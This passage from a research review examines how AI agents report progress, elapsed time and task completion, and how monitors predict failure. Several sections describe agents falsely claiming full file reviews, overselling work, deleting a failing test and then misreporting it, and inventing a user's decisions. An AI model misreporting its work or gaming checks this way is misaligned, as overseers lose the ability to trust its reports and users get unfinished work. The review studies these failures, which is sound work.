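The labels may be part of the problem. The errors were concentrated in tasks with several faults, where an agent repairs one fault and then asks the customer about the next. In everyday language the agent is gathering information at that point, but the correct label is "changed but not finished" because it has already made the first repair. An agent that describes what it is doing now, instead of its progress on the whole task, will keep choosing the wrong label.

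An older study by Bishop and colleagues fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues note that human annotators judged its screen-operating agents to have assessed their progress correctly 87.4% of the time. Those agents used much older models, so inability is unlikely to fully explain gpt-5.5's 11.5%. Asking the agent which faults it has repaired would avoid the ambiguity.

The newer models instead struggled when the task was complete. Gemini-3.8-flash, claude-opus-5 and gpt-6-astra were right in 74% to 100% of cases mid-task, but in only 48% to 64% after completion, where all their wrong labels named an earlier stage. Across the four OpenAI models in the table, mid-task accuracy rose with each release and accuracy after completion fell. Wang and colleagues warn against attributing this to the model generation alone, because settings such as the amount of reasoning also differed.

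Caution may explain many of the late errors. Of gpt-6-astra's 70 wrong labels after completion, 42 came before the customer had given any sign that the problem was solved, and 18 came in tasks where the agent had to transfer the customer to a human. The benchmark counts a transfer as the end of the task, but the customer's problem is still unsolved. The environment can also register a repair before the customer mentions it. An agent that waits for confirmation is behaving sensibly, even though its label is wrong by the benchmark's rules.

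Correct labels and successful work don't always go together either. In one gpt-5.5 run, both mid-task labels were wrong and the task still succeeded.

### Missing reports and wrong reports

Real conversations don't always reach each stage when it is convenient to test it, so Wang and colleagues built StageIF, which uses 12 scripted scenarios about scheduling and customer support. In such a task, a user might ask the assistant to move a meeting and notify the participants. The script fixes the conversation up to the checkpoint, including the assistant's earlier messages, and the model writes only the next reply.

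Once the meeting has moved, the model should tell the user that the notifications remain and end its reply with the marker for an unfinished task. The averages below weight the seven models in the main test equally.

| Point in the script | Correct reports, average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for details from the user | 58% | 22% and 84% |
| Details complete, waiting for confirmation | 13% | 0% and 58% |
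| First step done | 11% | 0% and 35% |
| Task finished | 68% | 54% and 98% |

Reports from six of the seven models were significantly less reliable before the end of a task than at the end, by 29 to 89 points. The exception was gpt-5.5, whose 4-point difference could be due to chance.

The curve resembles the one from the older models on τ²-bench, but the failures differ. On τ²-bench, at least 94% of the mid-task errors by gpt-4.1, gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5 were readable labels that named the wrong stage. In StageIF, the models mostly left out the marker or called a tool when they should have replied. Wrong stages accounted for 13.6 percentage points of the failures after the first step and less than 2 points elsewhere.

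A model that skips the report and sends the notifications may still know how far the task has come, so a missing marker is weak evidence that it doesn't. Wang and colleagues tested this by stating the correct stage in the conversation, so that the model only had to copy it. This barely helped; for the six models with a clear gap, even the upper confidence limit of the improvement was no more than a sixth of the gap.

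They tried several other remedies:

- **A constant marker.** Replacing the four stages with one word that never changed did not generally help, and it made several models less reliable.
- **A reminder at the end of the conversation.** At the two stages where an action was pending or had just happened, missing markers fell from 25.4% to 16.6% of replies. Tool calls in place of reports hardly changed (48.1% before, 49.7% after).
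- **More reasoning.** For four models, turning on reasoning changed accuracy before the end by between −12.5 and +7.5 points. Their gaps were 52 to 88 points.
- **A plain sentence.** Models gave a correct sentence about the task's status in 44% of the replies that required one, against 57% for the machine-readable marker.

By contrast, the models complied 99% of the time when they had to add a marker only to their final reply. So they can produce a marker and remember the instruction until the end, but they have trouble following an instruction that applies mid-task, while they are also doing other work.

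Wang and colleagues recovered many of the missing reports by asking the models directly. When they asked only for the current stage, the models answered all 2,654 requests and were right 98% of the time. But the correct answer was always that the agent needed more information, so a model that gave that answer out of habit would have scored just as well.

In all 820 cases where a model had already claimed completion too early, asking the same question again produced the same false claim. Even when the earlier claim was deleted from the history, at most 0.6% of answers were correct. A separate call is therefore a good way to get a report that the agent left out, but it may not correct an error of judgement.

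Models also reported completion when another system was supposed to finish the job. Wang and colleagues stopped a scripted task after its first step, removed the tool for the second step and added a note that another system would handle that step. The second step was still undone, so the correct marker did not change. Across nine models, false completion claims rose from 6.2% to 64.4% of replies.

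Some models may have meant only that their own part was done, so the result doesn't show that they thought the whole task was finished. In a follow-up with eight models, Wang and colleagues tested the two changes separately, and each increased false completion claims. Adding a marker for "my part is done, but the task is not" would show whether models can tell that situation apart from finishing the whole task. Until that is known, a harness that passes work between agents should not treat one agent's "completed" as the end of the task.

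### When the harness depends on the markers

Unreliable reports matter more when the harness uses them to decide whether a run continues. In the earlier comparison of eight models on 12 scenarios, Wang and colleagues' marker harness completed 40.8% of tasks. The harness without markers, which handed control back to the user whenever the model replied without calling a tool, completed 53.8%, a difference of 13 points (confidence interval 7.1 to 19.4).

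This comparison can't separate the effect of the stopping rule from that of the reporting instructions, which only the marker harness gave. False completion claims ended 1.6% of the marker harness's runs, far fewer than missing markers did. Some of the runs that ended early would have failed anyway. The average also covers large differences between models. Seven did better without markers, by 4 to 68 points, and one did worse by 25 points. Two models accounted for 110 of the 131 runs that ended because of a missing marker.

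Wang and colleagues give cleaner evidence about the stopping rule itself. They replayed 336 recorded runs to work out where each would have stopped under two rules. The harness would have stopped 114 runs correctly by relying on markers and 164 by reading the state of the environment, a difference of 15 percentage points. The runs were the same under both rules, so the reporting instructions can't explain this difference. The agents wrote the markers in either case, so the replay can't show whether writing them made the agents perform worse.

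Other details of a harness can matter more than the source of the stop signal. Wang and colleagues also tested a harness that tracked the task itself and sent the agent a message to continue when work remained. The agent completed 40.8% of tasks with one version of the message and 81.1% with a version that also allowed it to fill in missing details with default values.

### Elapsed time and time remaining

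When work lasts hours, a supervisor may want to know how long an agent has been working and how much longer it needs. Agents can estimate the time already spent well if they can see evidence of it. In the study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates for 23 finished tasks were typically off by a factor of 1.07 when it could see the full session. Without time cues, the factor was 5.38, or 1.7 when short quiz questions were excluded. Under the same conditions, without time cues or quiz questions, the factor was 1.4 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.0 for Claude Fable 5.1.

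Older models made larger errors, especially when they were stuck. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o six tasks that required several steps and tools. GPT-4o failed most of them. After runs of about ten minutes, it estimated it had worked for 30 seconds. A supervisor who relied on that figure would think the agent had barely started and leave it running. A simple remedy is to give agents a tool that returns the elapsed time. Agents in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's study gave almost exact answers when they had one.

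A clock doesn't show how much time a task still needs. The closest evidence comes from forecasts made before the start, when all the work remains. The three newer agents had a median forecast of 15 minutes, but their median running times were 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Individual forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6, 2.9 and 3.8 respectively. Sol's forecasts averaged about three times the actual running time, for both short and long tasks.

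If an agent doesn't revise an overestimate like this, its error about the remaining time grows as it works. Suppose a task takes 20 minutes and the agent forecasts 60. The agent has an accurate clock and subtracts the elapsed time from its forecast:

| Elapsed | True time left | Estimated time left | Overestimate | True share of time used | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 3 times | 0% | 0% |
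| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 times | 50% | 17% |
| 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 45 minutes | 9 times | 75% | 25% |

This agent would report that it had used 25% of the time it needed when it had actually used 75%. If it also counted unfinished requirements as met, as the household robots did, the same report would overstate how many requirements it had met and understate how much of the needed time it had used.

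The time remaining also depends on when the agent decides to stop. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set period, and tested each task with three different periods. Fable stopped early in 89% of the runs with the longest period, typically after 30% of the time. Astra kept much closer to the requested time, but in 14 of 158 runs that the researchers reviewed, it appeared to finish and then slept. Even an accurate measure of elapsed time therefore doesn't establish how long the agent spent working.

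Human projects also suffer from late overestimation, known as the "90% syndrome". Ford and Sterman (2003), in *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome*, describe projects that reach about 90% completion on schedule, then stall and take about twice as long as planned. One chip project had a 34-week schedule and appeared to be 79% complete at the deadline. Tests of two prototypes then revealed faults that required more design work, and the project finished in week 81. Abdel-Hamid (1988), in *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, simulated a NASA software project and traced the problem to the interaction between underestimation and poor visibility, which made progress hard to measure precisely. The household robots have a similar visibility problem because they count work as done before confirming that it succeeded. But underestimation is a less likely cause for current agents,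 which mostly expect their tasks to take longer than they do.

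## How early a report can warn of failure

An operator watching a run can let the agent continue, interrupt it with a warning or a request to reflect, or stop it and start again. To decide between continuing and restarting, Shen and colleagues compare the chance that the current run will succeed if it continues with the chance that a fresh run would succeed on the remaining budget. They favor restarting when the fresh run's chance is higher by a chosen margin.

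Suppose an agent solves a task in 60% of full runs of 100 steps, but in only 25% within the first 40 steps. At step 60, an operator with no extra steps should let the run continue if its chance of success is above 25%, since a restart would have only 40 steps. If the operator can allow another 100 steps, that threshold rises towards 60%. The operator can estimate a fresh start's chance of success from past runs, but needs the agent's report or an outside monitor to estimate the current run's. Either is useful only if it distinguishes failing runs from successful ones while there are still steps to save.

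### Search agents' confidence at halfway and at the end

The most thorough test of self-reports is Li and colleagues' study of web-search agents. They ran five open-weight models, from 27 billion to about a trillion parameters, on 200 questions from BrowseComp, 289 from its Chinese counterpart and 157 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model attempted each question eight times, for a total of 25,840 runs, with up to 80 tool calls per run. They recorded the agent's stated confidence and calculated four other measures from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. One was entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread over many possible next words.

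Halfway through the runs, none of the five signals had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Stated confidence was the best signal throughout, and its mean AUROC jumped to 0.85 at the last step. The table shows its AUROC for each model, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Model | 20% of run | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
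| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

More complex statistics barely helped. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the current confidence raised the halfway figure from 0.60 to 0.62, and classifiers that combined all five signals did no better than stated confidence alone. The early figures were also poor when Li and colleagues asked one model about its current path instead of its next action.

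### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to *path switching*, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. Their example is a BrowseComp question that asks which headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s (Francis L. Bartels).

| Step | Action | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for headmasters who became ambassadors | 70% |
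| 2 | Search again with similar words | 65% |
| 3 | Switch to headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Switch to a search that combines the laureate, the school and the ambassador | 55% |
| 5 | Read the page on Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Search for Nobel laureates from his school | 90% |
| 7 | Confirm the answer | 95% |

The agent's confidence was lowest at step 4, on the search that led to the answer. An operator who stopped every run when confidence fell below 60% would have stopped this one just before it succeeded. The low numbers were reasonable ratings of the early searches, but the agent was about to abandon those searches.

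Li and colleagues looked for switches of approach by searching the transcripts for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs (an average of 8.5 per run), 70% of runs on the Chinese benchmark (4.7 per run) and 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam (1.3 per run). These are probably undercounts, because in a check against 200 hand-labelled runs, the search found only 76% of the steps where a person saw a switch. It almost never flagged a step wrongly.

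In the five steps before the last switch, the correlation between confidence and a correct answer was below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after the switch, it had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5. Near the end, confidence also rose by 15 points in correct runs and fell by 6 points in incorrect ones, as described earlier.

Question difficulty could explain this result, because agents switch more often on hard questions. Li and colleagues therefore split GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs by how often the model solved each question. From the step before the last switch to five steps after it, AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones.

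That makes difficulty an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern, but it doesn't establish that switching causes the weak early signal. Nobody can tell which switch is the last until the run is over, and the steps after it are closer to the end, where confidence is more informative anyway. An agent may also stop switching because it has found a good lead. The curve has much the same shape on Humanity's Last Exam, where most runs contain no detected switch. A useful control would measure the correlation in runs without a switch, at steps equally far from the end. If confidence is just as informative there, distance from the end explains the rise better than the last switch does.

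### Earlier signals in coding tasks

Confidence was more informative when agents worked from a command line. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the halfway AUROC was 0.655 for Qwen3.5-27B, 0.717 for GLM-4.7 and 0.781 for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. GLM-4.7's intermediate AUROCs on the three research benchmarks were 0.56 to 0.62.

Li and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the lasting effects of the agent's actions. A fruitless web search changes nothing, so the agent can try another path and lose only time. A bad edit or a broken installation stays in place and constrains later steps, so an agent that is doing badly halfway is more likely to end badly. Consistent with this, they used a set of phrases to detect switches and found them in 50% of Terminal-Bench runs, with an average of 2.1 per run.

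Another possible explanation is that these AUROCs, which are pooled across tasks, partly measure how well an agent recognises hard tasks. If difficulty is easier to recognise in command-line tasks than in search questions, the coding figures will be higher for that reason alone. Lasting effects also don't guarantee a good signal. In Kaddour and colleagues' software repairs, where edits persist too, a second copy of the model had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.64 at the halfway point.

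### What a threshold does to 1,000 runs

An operator who acts on confidence has to pick a threshold. Li and colleagues tested two, 80% and 90%, and flagged every run with confidence below the threshold as a predicted failure. *Precision* is the share of flagged runs that fail, and *recall* is the share of failing runs that are flagged. On average 62% of the runs failed, so flagging runs at random would give a precision of 62%. The counts below apply their averages to 1,000 runs, of which 620 fail and 380 succeed.

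| Checkpoint and threshold | Precision | Recall | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway, below 80% | 68% | 62% | 384 | 181 |
| Halfway, below 90% | 64% | 96% | 595 | 335 |
| End, below 80% | 95% | 46% | 285 | 15 |
| End, below 90% | 88% | 76% | 471 | 64 |

Halfway through the task, the 80% threshold would stop nearly half of the runs that were going to succeed. The 90% threshold flags almost every failure at that point, but only because it flags 930 of the 1,000 runs. At the end of the task, it flags three quarters of the failures and about one in six successes.

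Subtracting the agents' average overconfidence wouldn't rescue the halfway check, because the runs would stay in the same order.

### Interrupting during a run or restarting after it

Li and colleagues then tested what happens when a harness acts on these reports. They used Zhang and colleagues' reflection method for interruption, with a threshold of 80% confidence, and a variant of *BrowseConf* (2025) for restarting. *BrowseConf* lets the agent finish and accepts the answer if the agent's final confidence reaches a threshold, here 90%. Otherwise the agent starts again, up to ten attempts in all. In the variant, the harness also tells the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong.

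Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, with both models tested and on all three benchmarks, and each further attempt raised accuracy again. This is good practical evidence for research tasks, but it doesn't isolate the value of waiting, because the two methods differ both in when they act and in what they do. Restarting after the finish also saves nothing on the failed attempt, which has already run in full, so the report only helps the operator decide whether to run another.

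Interrupting an agent can make it do worse even when the failure predictions are accurate. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic that predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, these interventions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to about 38% at best. GLM-4.7's success rate stayed the same or fell by up to 4 points.

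Their explanation is a simple balance. Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

and intervention helps only if p is greater than d / (r + d). With Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, the text game of household tasks, a pilot on 50 tasks gave r of about 12% and d of about 56%, so intervention would pay only if more than 82% of runs failed. About 89% did, and in the full test of 202 tasks success rose from 5.8% to 8.6% with the better-supported method. The pilot had only about five successes per pass from which to estimate d, so the threshold itself is rough. Still, a pilot like this tells an operator something that no AUROC can.

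### Outside monitors and methods that read the whole run

A second model that reads the agent's work may also be able to warn of failure. In a small experiment, Li and colleagues had GLM-5.1 read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs and look for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, GLM-5.1's AUROC was 0.68, against 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. It was still higher at the 90% point (0.77 against 0.70), but at the end the agent's confidence did much better (0.93 against 0.81).

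Several trained monitors appear to do better still:

- Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, turned recorded runs into a map of the states agents pass through, and predicted failure from it with an AUROC of up to 0.94.
- Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, read the internal activations of small models. On a crafting game, AUROC was already 0.86 after the first round with one model, though with another model on WebShop it was near chance. In the best case, they could save 60% of the generated text while sparing 90% of the runs that would have succeeded.
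- Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, trained classifiers on other agents' attempts at the same benchmark. These saved 13% to 26% of steps and called the outcome correctly in 89% to 97% of the runs they stopped.

EarlyEval suits developers testing a new agent on old tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, it can compare the agent's edits with the known solution, which nobody has for a new task.

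These figures are also pooled across tasks. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of pooling, using large collections of repeated runs by the same agent on the same task. On 80,036 coding runs, a predictor that used only each task's failure rate reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945. Its within-task AUROC was 0.5, because it gave every run of a task the same score.

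They then retested the monitors by comparing successes and failures at the same task. Their reconstruction of Cho and colleagues' method had a within-task AUROC of 0.507 after one turn. EarlyEval scored up to 0.72 on pooled tasks before the agent had acted, but only 0.49 to 0.52 within tasks after the first step. Probes of the activations of two larger coding models averaged about 0.51. The probe test used different models and tasks from Ruan and colleagues', so it casts doubt on their early signal but doesn't refute it.

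The retest also shows that setting checkpoints at a fraction of a run's final length, as Li and colleagues did, can make an early warning look more accurate than it is. With the reconstructed method, the AUROC was 0.63 at a checkpoint 25% of the way through the run, but 0.57 at a fixed checkpoint after a similar number of turns.

Within-task signals grew stronger as runs went on, but mainly for weaker models. For three older Llama models, the AUROC rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed at about 0.50 throughout. Across 17 models on another benchmark, the AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Stronger agents may make fewer of the obvious mistakes that a monitor can catch early.

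The best evidence on the other side is in *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026). Its model, Precog-RM, compares a run with labelled successes and failures at the same task, so task difficulty can't explain its results. On complete runs, its AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.95. When used during runs, it stopped a run only if its confidence was at least 90%. It stopped 45% of customer-service runs and 37% of runs on a tool-use benchmark. Its predictions were correct for 84% and 90% of the stopped runs, respectively, and stopping them saved 20% and 16% of all steps. On simulated medical diagnosis, its performance was near chance.

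So failing and successful attempts at the same task can look different before they end. But Precog-RM needs several finished attempts at that task, including both successes and failures. Developers have these when they train an agent by repeating tasks, as Gill and colleagues did, but an operator running a new task once does not. In that training, one Precog-RM setting cut compute by 47%, but the trained agent solved 31.9% of test tasks instead of 35.0%.

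### Restarting before the end

A monitor can be useful without being right about most runs if a false alarm does little damage. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor, FailFast, that reads the task and the agent's last eight steps. It raises no alarm in the first 20 steps. After an alarm, the run is stopped and the same model starts a new one without the old conversation, but it can look at the code edits from the stopped run and decide whether to use them.

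They tested this on 100 software repairs with Qwen3.6-27B, which solved 66.6% without any monitor. At the most permissive setting, FailFast stopped 38.8% of runs, and 58.8% of those would have failed. In 1,000 runs, that means 228 failing runs and 160 successful ones:

| After the alarm | Failures rescued | Successes lost | Net gain | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from nothing | 46 of 228 | 44 of 160 | +2 | 66.8% |
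| Restart with the old edits available | 66 of 228 | 14 of 160 | +52 | 71.8% |

The alarms were the same in both rows. Nearly all the gain came from keeping the edits, which let most wrongly stopped runs recover. This approach used 44% more tokens than running each task once. An operator who wants to save money can use a stricter setting, with a target of stopping no more than 5% of successful runs. That setting caught 30% of failures and saved 20% of tokens.

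The result for restarts from scratch agrees with Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' replay of recorded runs under a fixed token budget. Stopping runs early and using the saved tokens for other attempts raised the number of solved tasks only when the monitor's within-task AUROC after five turns was about 0.84 to 0.93. The early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55. Choosing which tasks to attempt worked far better. With a budget of 2 million tokens, a policy that used another model's success rates solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 for trying the tasks in turn. The policy also knew in advance how many tokens each task used on average, so a real operator would gain less.

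In a calculation based on Shen and colleagues' measurements, restarting at the right moment raised expected success from 44% to 57%. Those measurements required about 331 continuations per failed run. Restarting where a frontier model had marked the first mistake lowered expected success by 3 to 8 points, even though the model had read the whole transcript.

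## Checking the agent's claim that it has finished

After a run ends, a supervisor can examine the work instead of predicting how it will turn out. An agent may claim to have finished despite any of four kinds of failure, and detecting each kind requires different evidence.

| Failure | Example | Evidence that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The work is wrong | The agent repairs a plugin, but it still hangs when the user starts it | A test of the result that the agent did not choose |
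| The work was not done | The agent reports that all tests pass but never ran them | The log of its commands |
| The report leaves out a gap | The agent reads 60 of 100 files and presents its findings without mentioning the other 40 | The task's requirements and the log, read against the report |
| The agent stops early | Seven models end the legal task described earlier with about 20 minutes left | The time left, the unmet requirements and the recorded reason for stopping |

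False reports and unfinished work can occur separately. An agent may repair the code correctly but make a false claim about testing, or stop halfway and report that honestly. An unfinished session is weak evidence that the agent gave up. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 coding sessions, does not count such a session against the agent by default, because the developer may have closed it or it may have hit a limit. The study makes an exception when the agent refused the task or departed from it before the end.

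An agent's report can be false even when its tests pass. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the code the user was waiting for had not changed.

### False claims of a complete review

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examines the second and third failures with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. The agent has to audit the security of a billing service, review an infrastructure configuration, decide whether a payments service is ready for release, vet 240 mathematical proofs, or plan a software team's work from 519 documents. It also has to report how it scoped the review. Nothing is broken or missing,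 and the files for each task fit within the context window of every proprietary model tested.

Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks. There were 1,140 runs in total.

A program counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to that file had reached the agent. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. A judge model then compared each final report with the list of touched files. Of the 774 incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review in 409, did not mention the gap in 213 and disclosed it in 152. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups, which make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, misleading.

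This criterion compares what the agent reports having read with what the log records it receiving, so the judge model doesn't have to assess the agent's intent or whether its findings are correct. A false claim gets the same verdict whether the agent lied or lost track of its files. The judge model still has to interpret some phrases, such as whether "reviewed the repository" claims that the agent read every file.

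| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Disclosed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
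| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 18% |

Grok-4.6 would rank as by far the most honest model if only false statements counted. When silence also counts against a model, Claude Opus 5 ranks first, although it still made a false claim in 59% of its incomplete runs.

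Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by runs that touched every file. Part of that difference may reflect which tasks produced the most false claims, because the figures pool tasks whose defects differ in difficulty. Runs that disclosed that their review was incomplete missed the most, 76.8%, so agents seem to miss defects mainly because they haven't read the relevant lines, not because they make a false claim. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when all the evidence had reached them and 1.8% when it had not. The false claim matters because it gives the user no reason to look again.

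A complete log of file reads doesn't prove that an agent reviewed the files carefully. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off on a single faulty proof. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form and claimed to have checked the argument line by line.

In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the use of subagents, which are extra copies of the agent that do parts of the work. The agents left 342 of 600 reviews incomplete when subagents were forbidden and 195 of 600 when they were required. The number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 because far fewer reviews were incomplete. However, the misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

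These rates don't describe agents' work in general, because the researchers deliberately made the tasks demanding after simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude models.

### Why rates from ordinary use are lower

The rates are lower in real coding sessions. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, written for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of logs that developers had agreed to share, and from Transluce's own use of coding agents. Zhang used a judge model to look for "overselling", which would leave a reasonable user with a better picture of the work than the evidence supports. Yang, He and colleagues also drew on SWE-chat. They took one work report from each of 435 randomly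 sampled sessions and checked its claims against the earlier record of the session. In 162 of the reports, at least one claim was false or unsupported.

| Sample | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OverclaimBench, 774 incomplete runs | A false claim of a full review, or silence about the gap | 80.4% |
| OverclaimBench, all 1,140 runs | The same | 54.6% |
| SWE-chat, 435 reports | At least one false or unsupported claim | 37.2% |
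| SWE-chat, 4,788 sessions | Any overselling | 34.7% |
| SWE-chat, 4,788 sessions | Severe overselling | 1.8% |
| Transluce, 3,627 sessions | Any overselling | 5.7% |
| Transluce, 3,627 sessions | Severe overselling | 0.1% |

In Zhang's study, the rate of severe misconduct is about 1% across both collections. The opening summary gives around 2% for 8,600 sessions, but that is the rate for SWE-chat alone. Misconduct counts as severe only if it is flagrant or has serious consequences, such as untested code going live. One agent deleted a failing test and then said it had converted the integration tests. In another session, a broken tool returned 16 empty answers to questions meant for the user. The agent invented the user's decisions and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as settled.

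The rate of unfaithful reporting also depends on what is counted. The detection results from Yang, He and colleagues imply that about one in five of the claims they checked was unfaithful, but 37% of the reports contained at least one such claim, since a report with many claims has more chances to include one. As Smyth and colleagues note, inaccurate self-reporting made up 23% of the problems identified in the study of 20,574 sessions, which doesn't mean that it occurred in 23% of sessions.

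The measured rate of overselling depends heavily on which sessions are studied, even when the definition stays the same. Zhang used the same rubric on both collections and found overselling six times as often in SWE-chat. The two groups of users may have had different tasks, habits and models. About 78% of the SWE-chat sessions in this analysis came from Claude Opus 4.6, so the SWE-chat result mostly describes one older model.

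The two overall rates from SWE-chat, 34.7% and 37.2%, are close but measure different things. Zhang's judge read every message in a session, which gave it more chances to find a false claim. It also excluded claims that would not mislead a reasonable user and cases where the agent could not easily have reported accurately. Reading every message tends to raise the rate and the exclusions lower it, so the effects may partly cancel out.

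### Completion honesty in system cards

Developers now measure some of this themselves and publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores false completion claims in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding traffic.

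A model that does well on one of these tests may do poorly on another. Digital Applied (2026) reports that in Anthropic's test of code summaries, Claude Fable 5 was dishonest in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet on OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39% of all its runs. Training models not to make false claims has not solved the problem. After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI rewarded models for admitting failure on impossible tasks, but the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs.

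The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers a related form of dishonesty. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often followed system prompts that asked it to make claims it knew were false. This tests whether a model will lie when told to, whereas the OverclaimBench agents were not told to lie.

### What summaries leave out

Even a report with no false claims omits most of what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared final reports with logs in 5,115 SWE-chat sessions. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. Much of this omission is ordinary summarizing, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Incompleteness was also a poor sign of trouble, because reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more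 of the actions when the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than when the code was kept.

Omissions matter more when they concern something a supervisor would act on. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent working on the Django web framework noticed that its change could cause a server error for some users if they changed their password and then opened the site on another device. The agent's reports never conveyed this condition.

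Xu and colleagues measured such losses by asking 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, including failures, decisions and risks. A model that read the full record scored 92.7%, while one that read only the agent's reports scored 52.0%. The gap remained at the end of 30 repairs that passed hidden tests, with scores of 91.9% and 57.1%. Some questions covered details that no supervisor would need, but the gap was still 36 points on a sample of questions that two models had labeled as relevant to supervision.

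The largest group of lost facts were mentioned in the report, but without enough detail. One report referred to a test with a fake database tool but didn't identify the two scripts or explain what each one checked. Searching a report for keywords would therefore make it look more informative than it is.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent had departed from its original plan, the more the sequence of actions in its report resembled the plan rather than the log (rank correlation 0.55). Their method sorts actions into six broad types, such as reading and writing, so the resemblance doesn't show that any particular report was false. Still, a planned step that appears in the report but not in the log is a good place to start checking.

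### Comparing claims with the log

The rubric in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* can be adapted into a procedure for a human or a model:

1. List every statement about what the agent did, what works or what it verified, including statements in checklists and commit messages.
2. For each statement, find the action or output in the log that would establish it.
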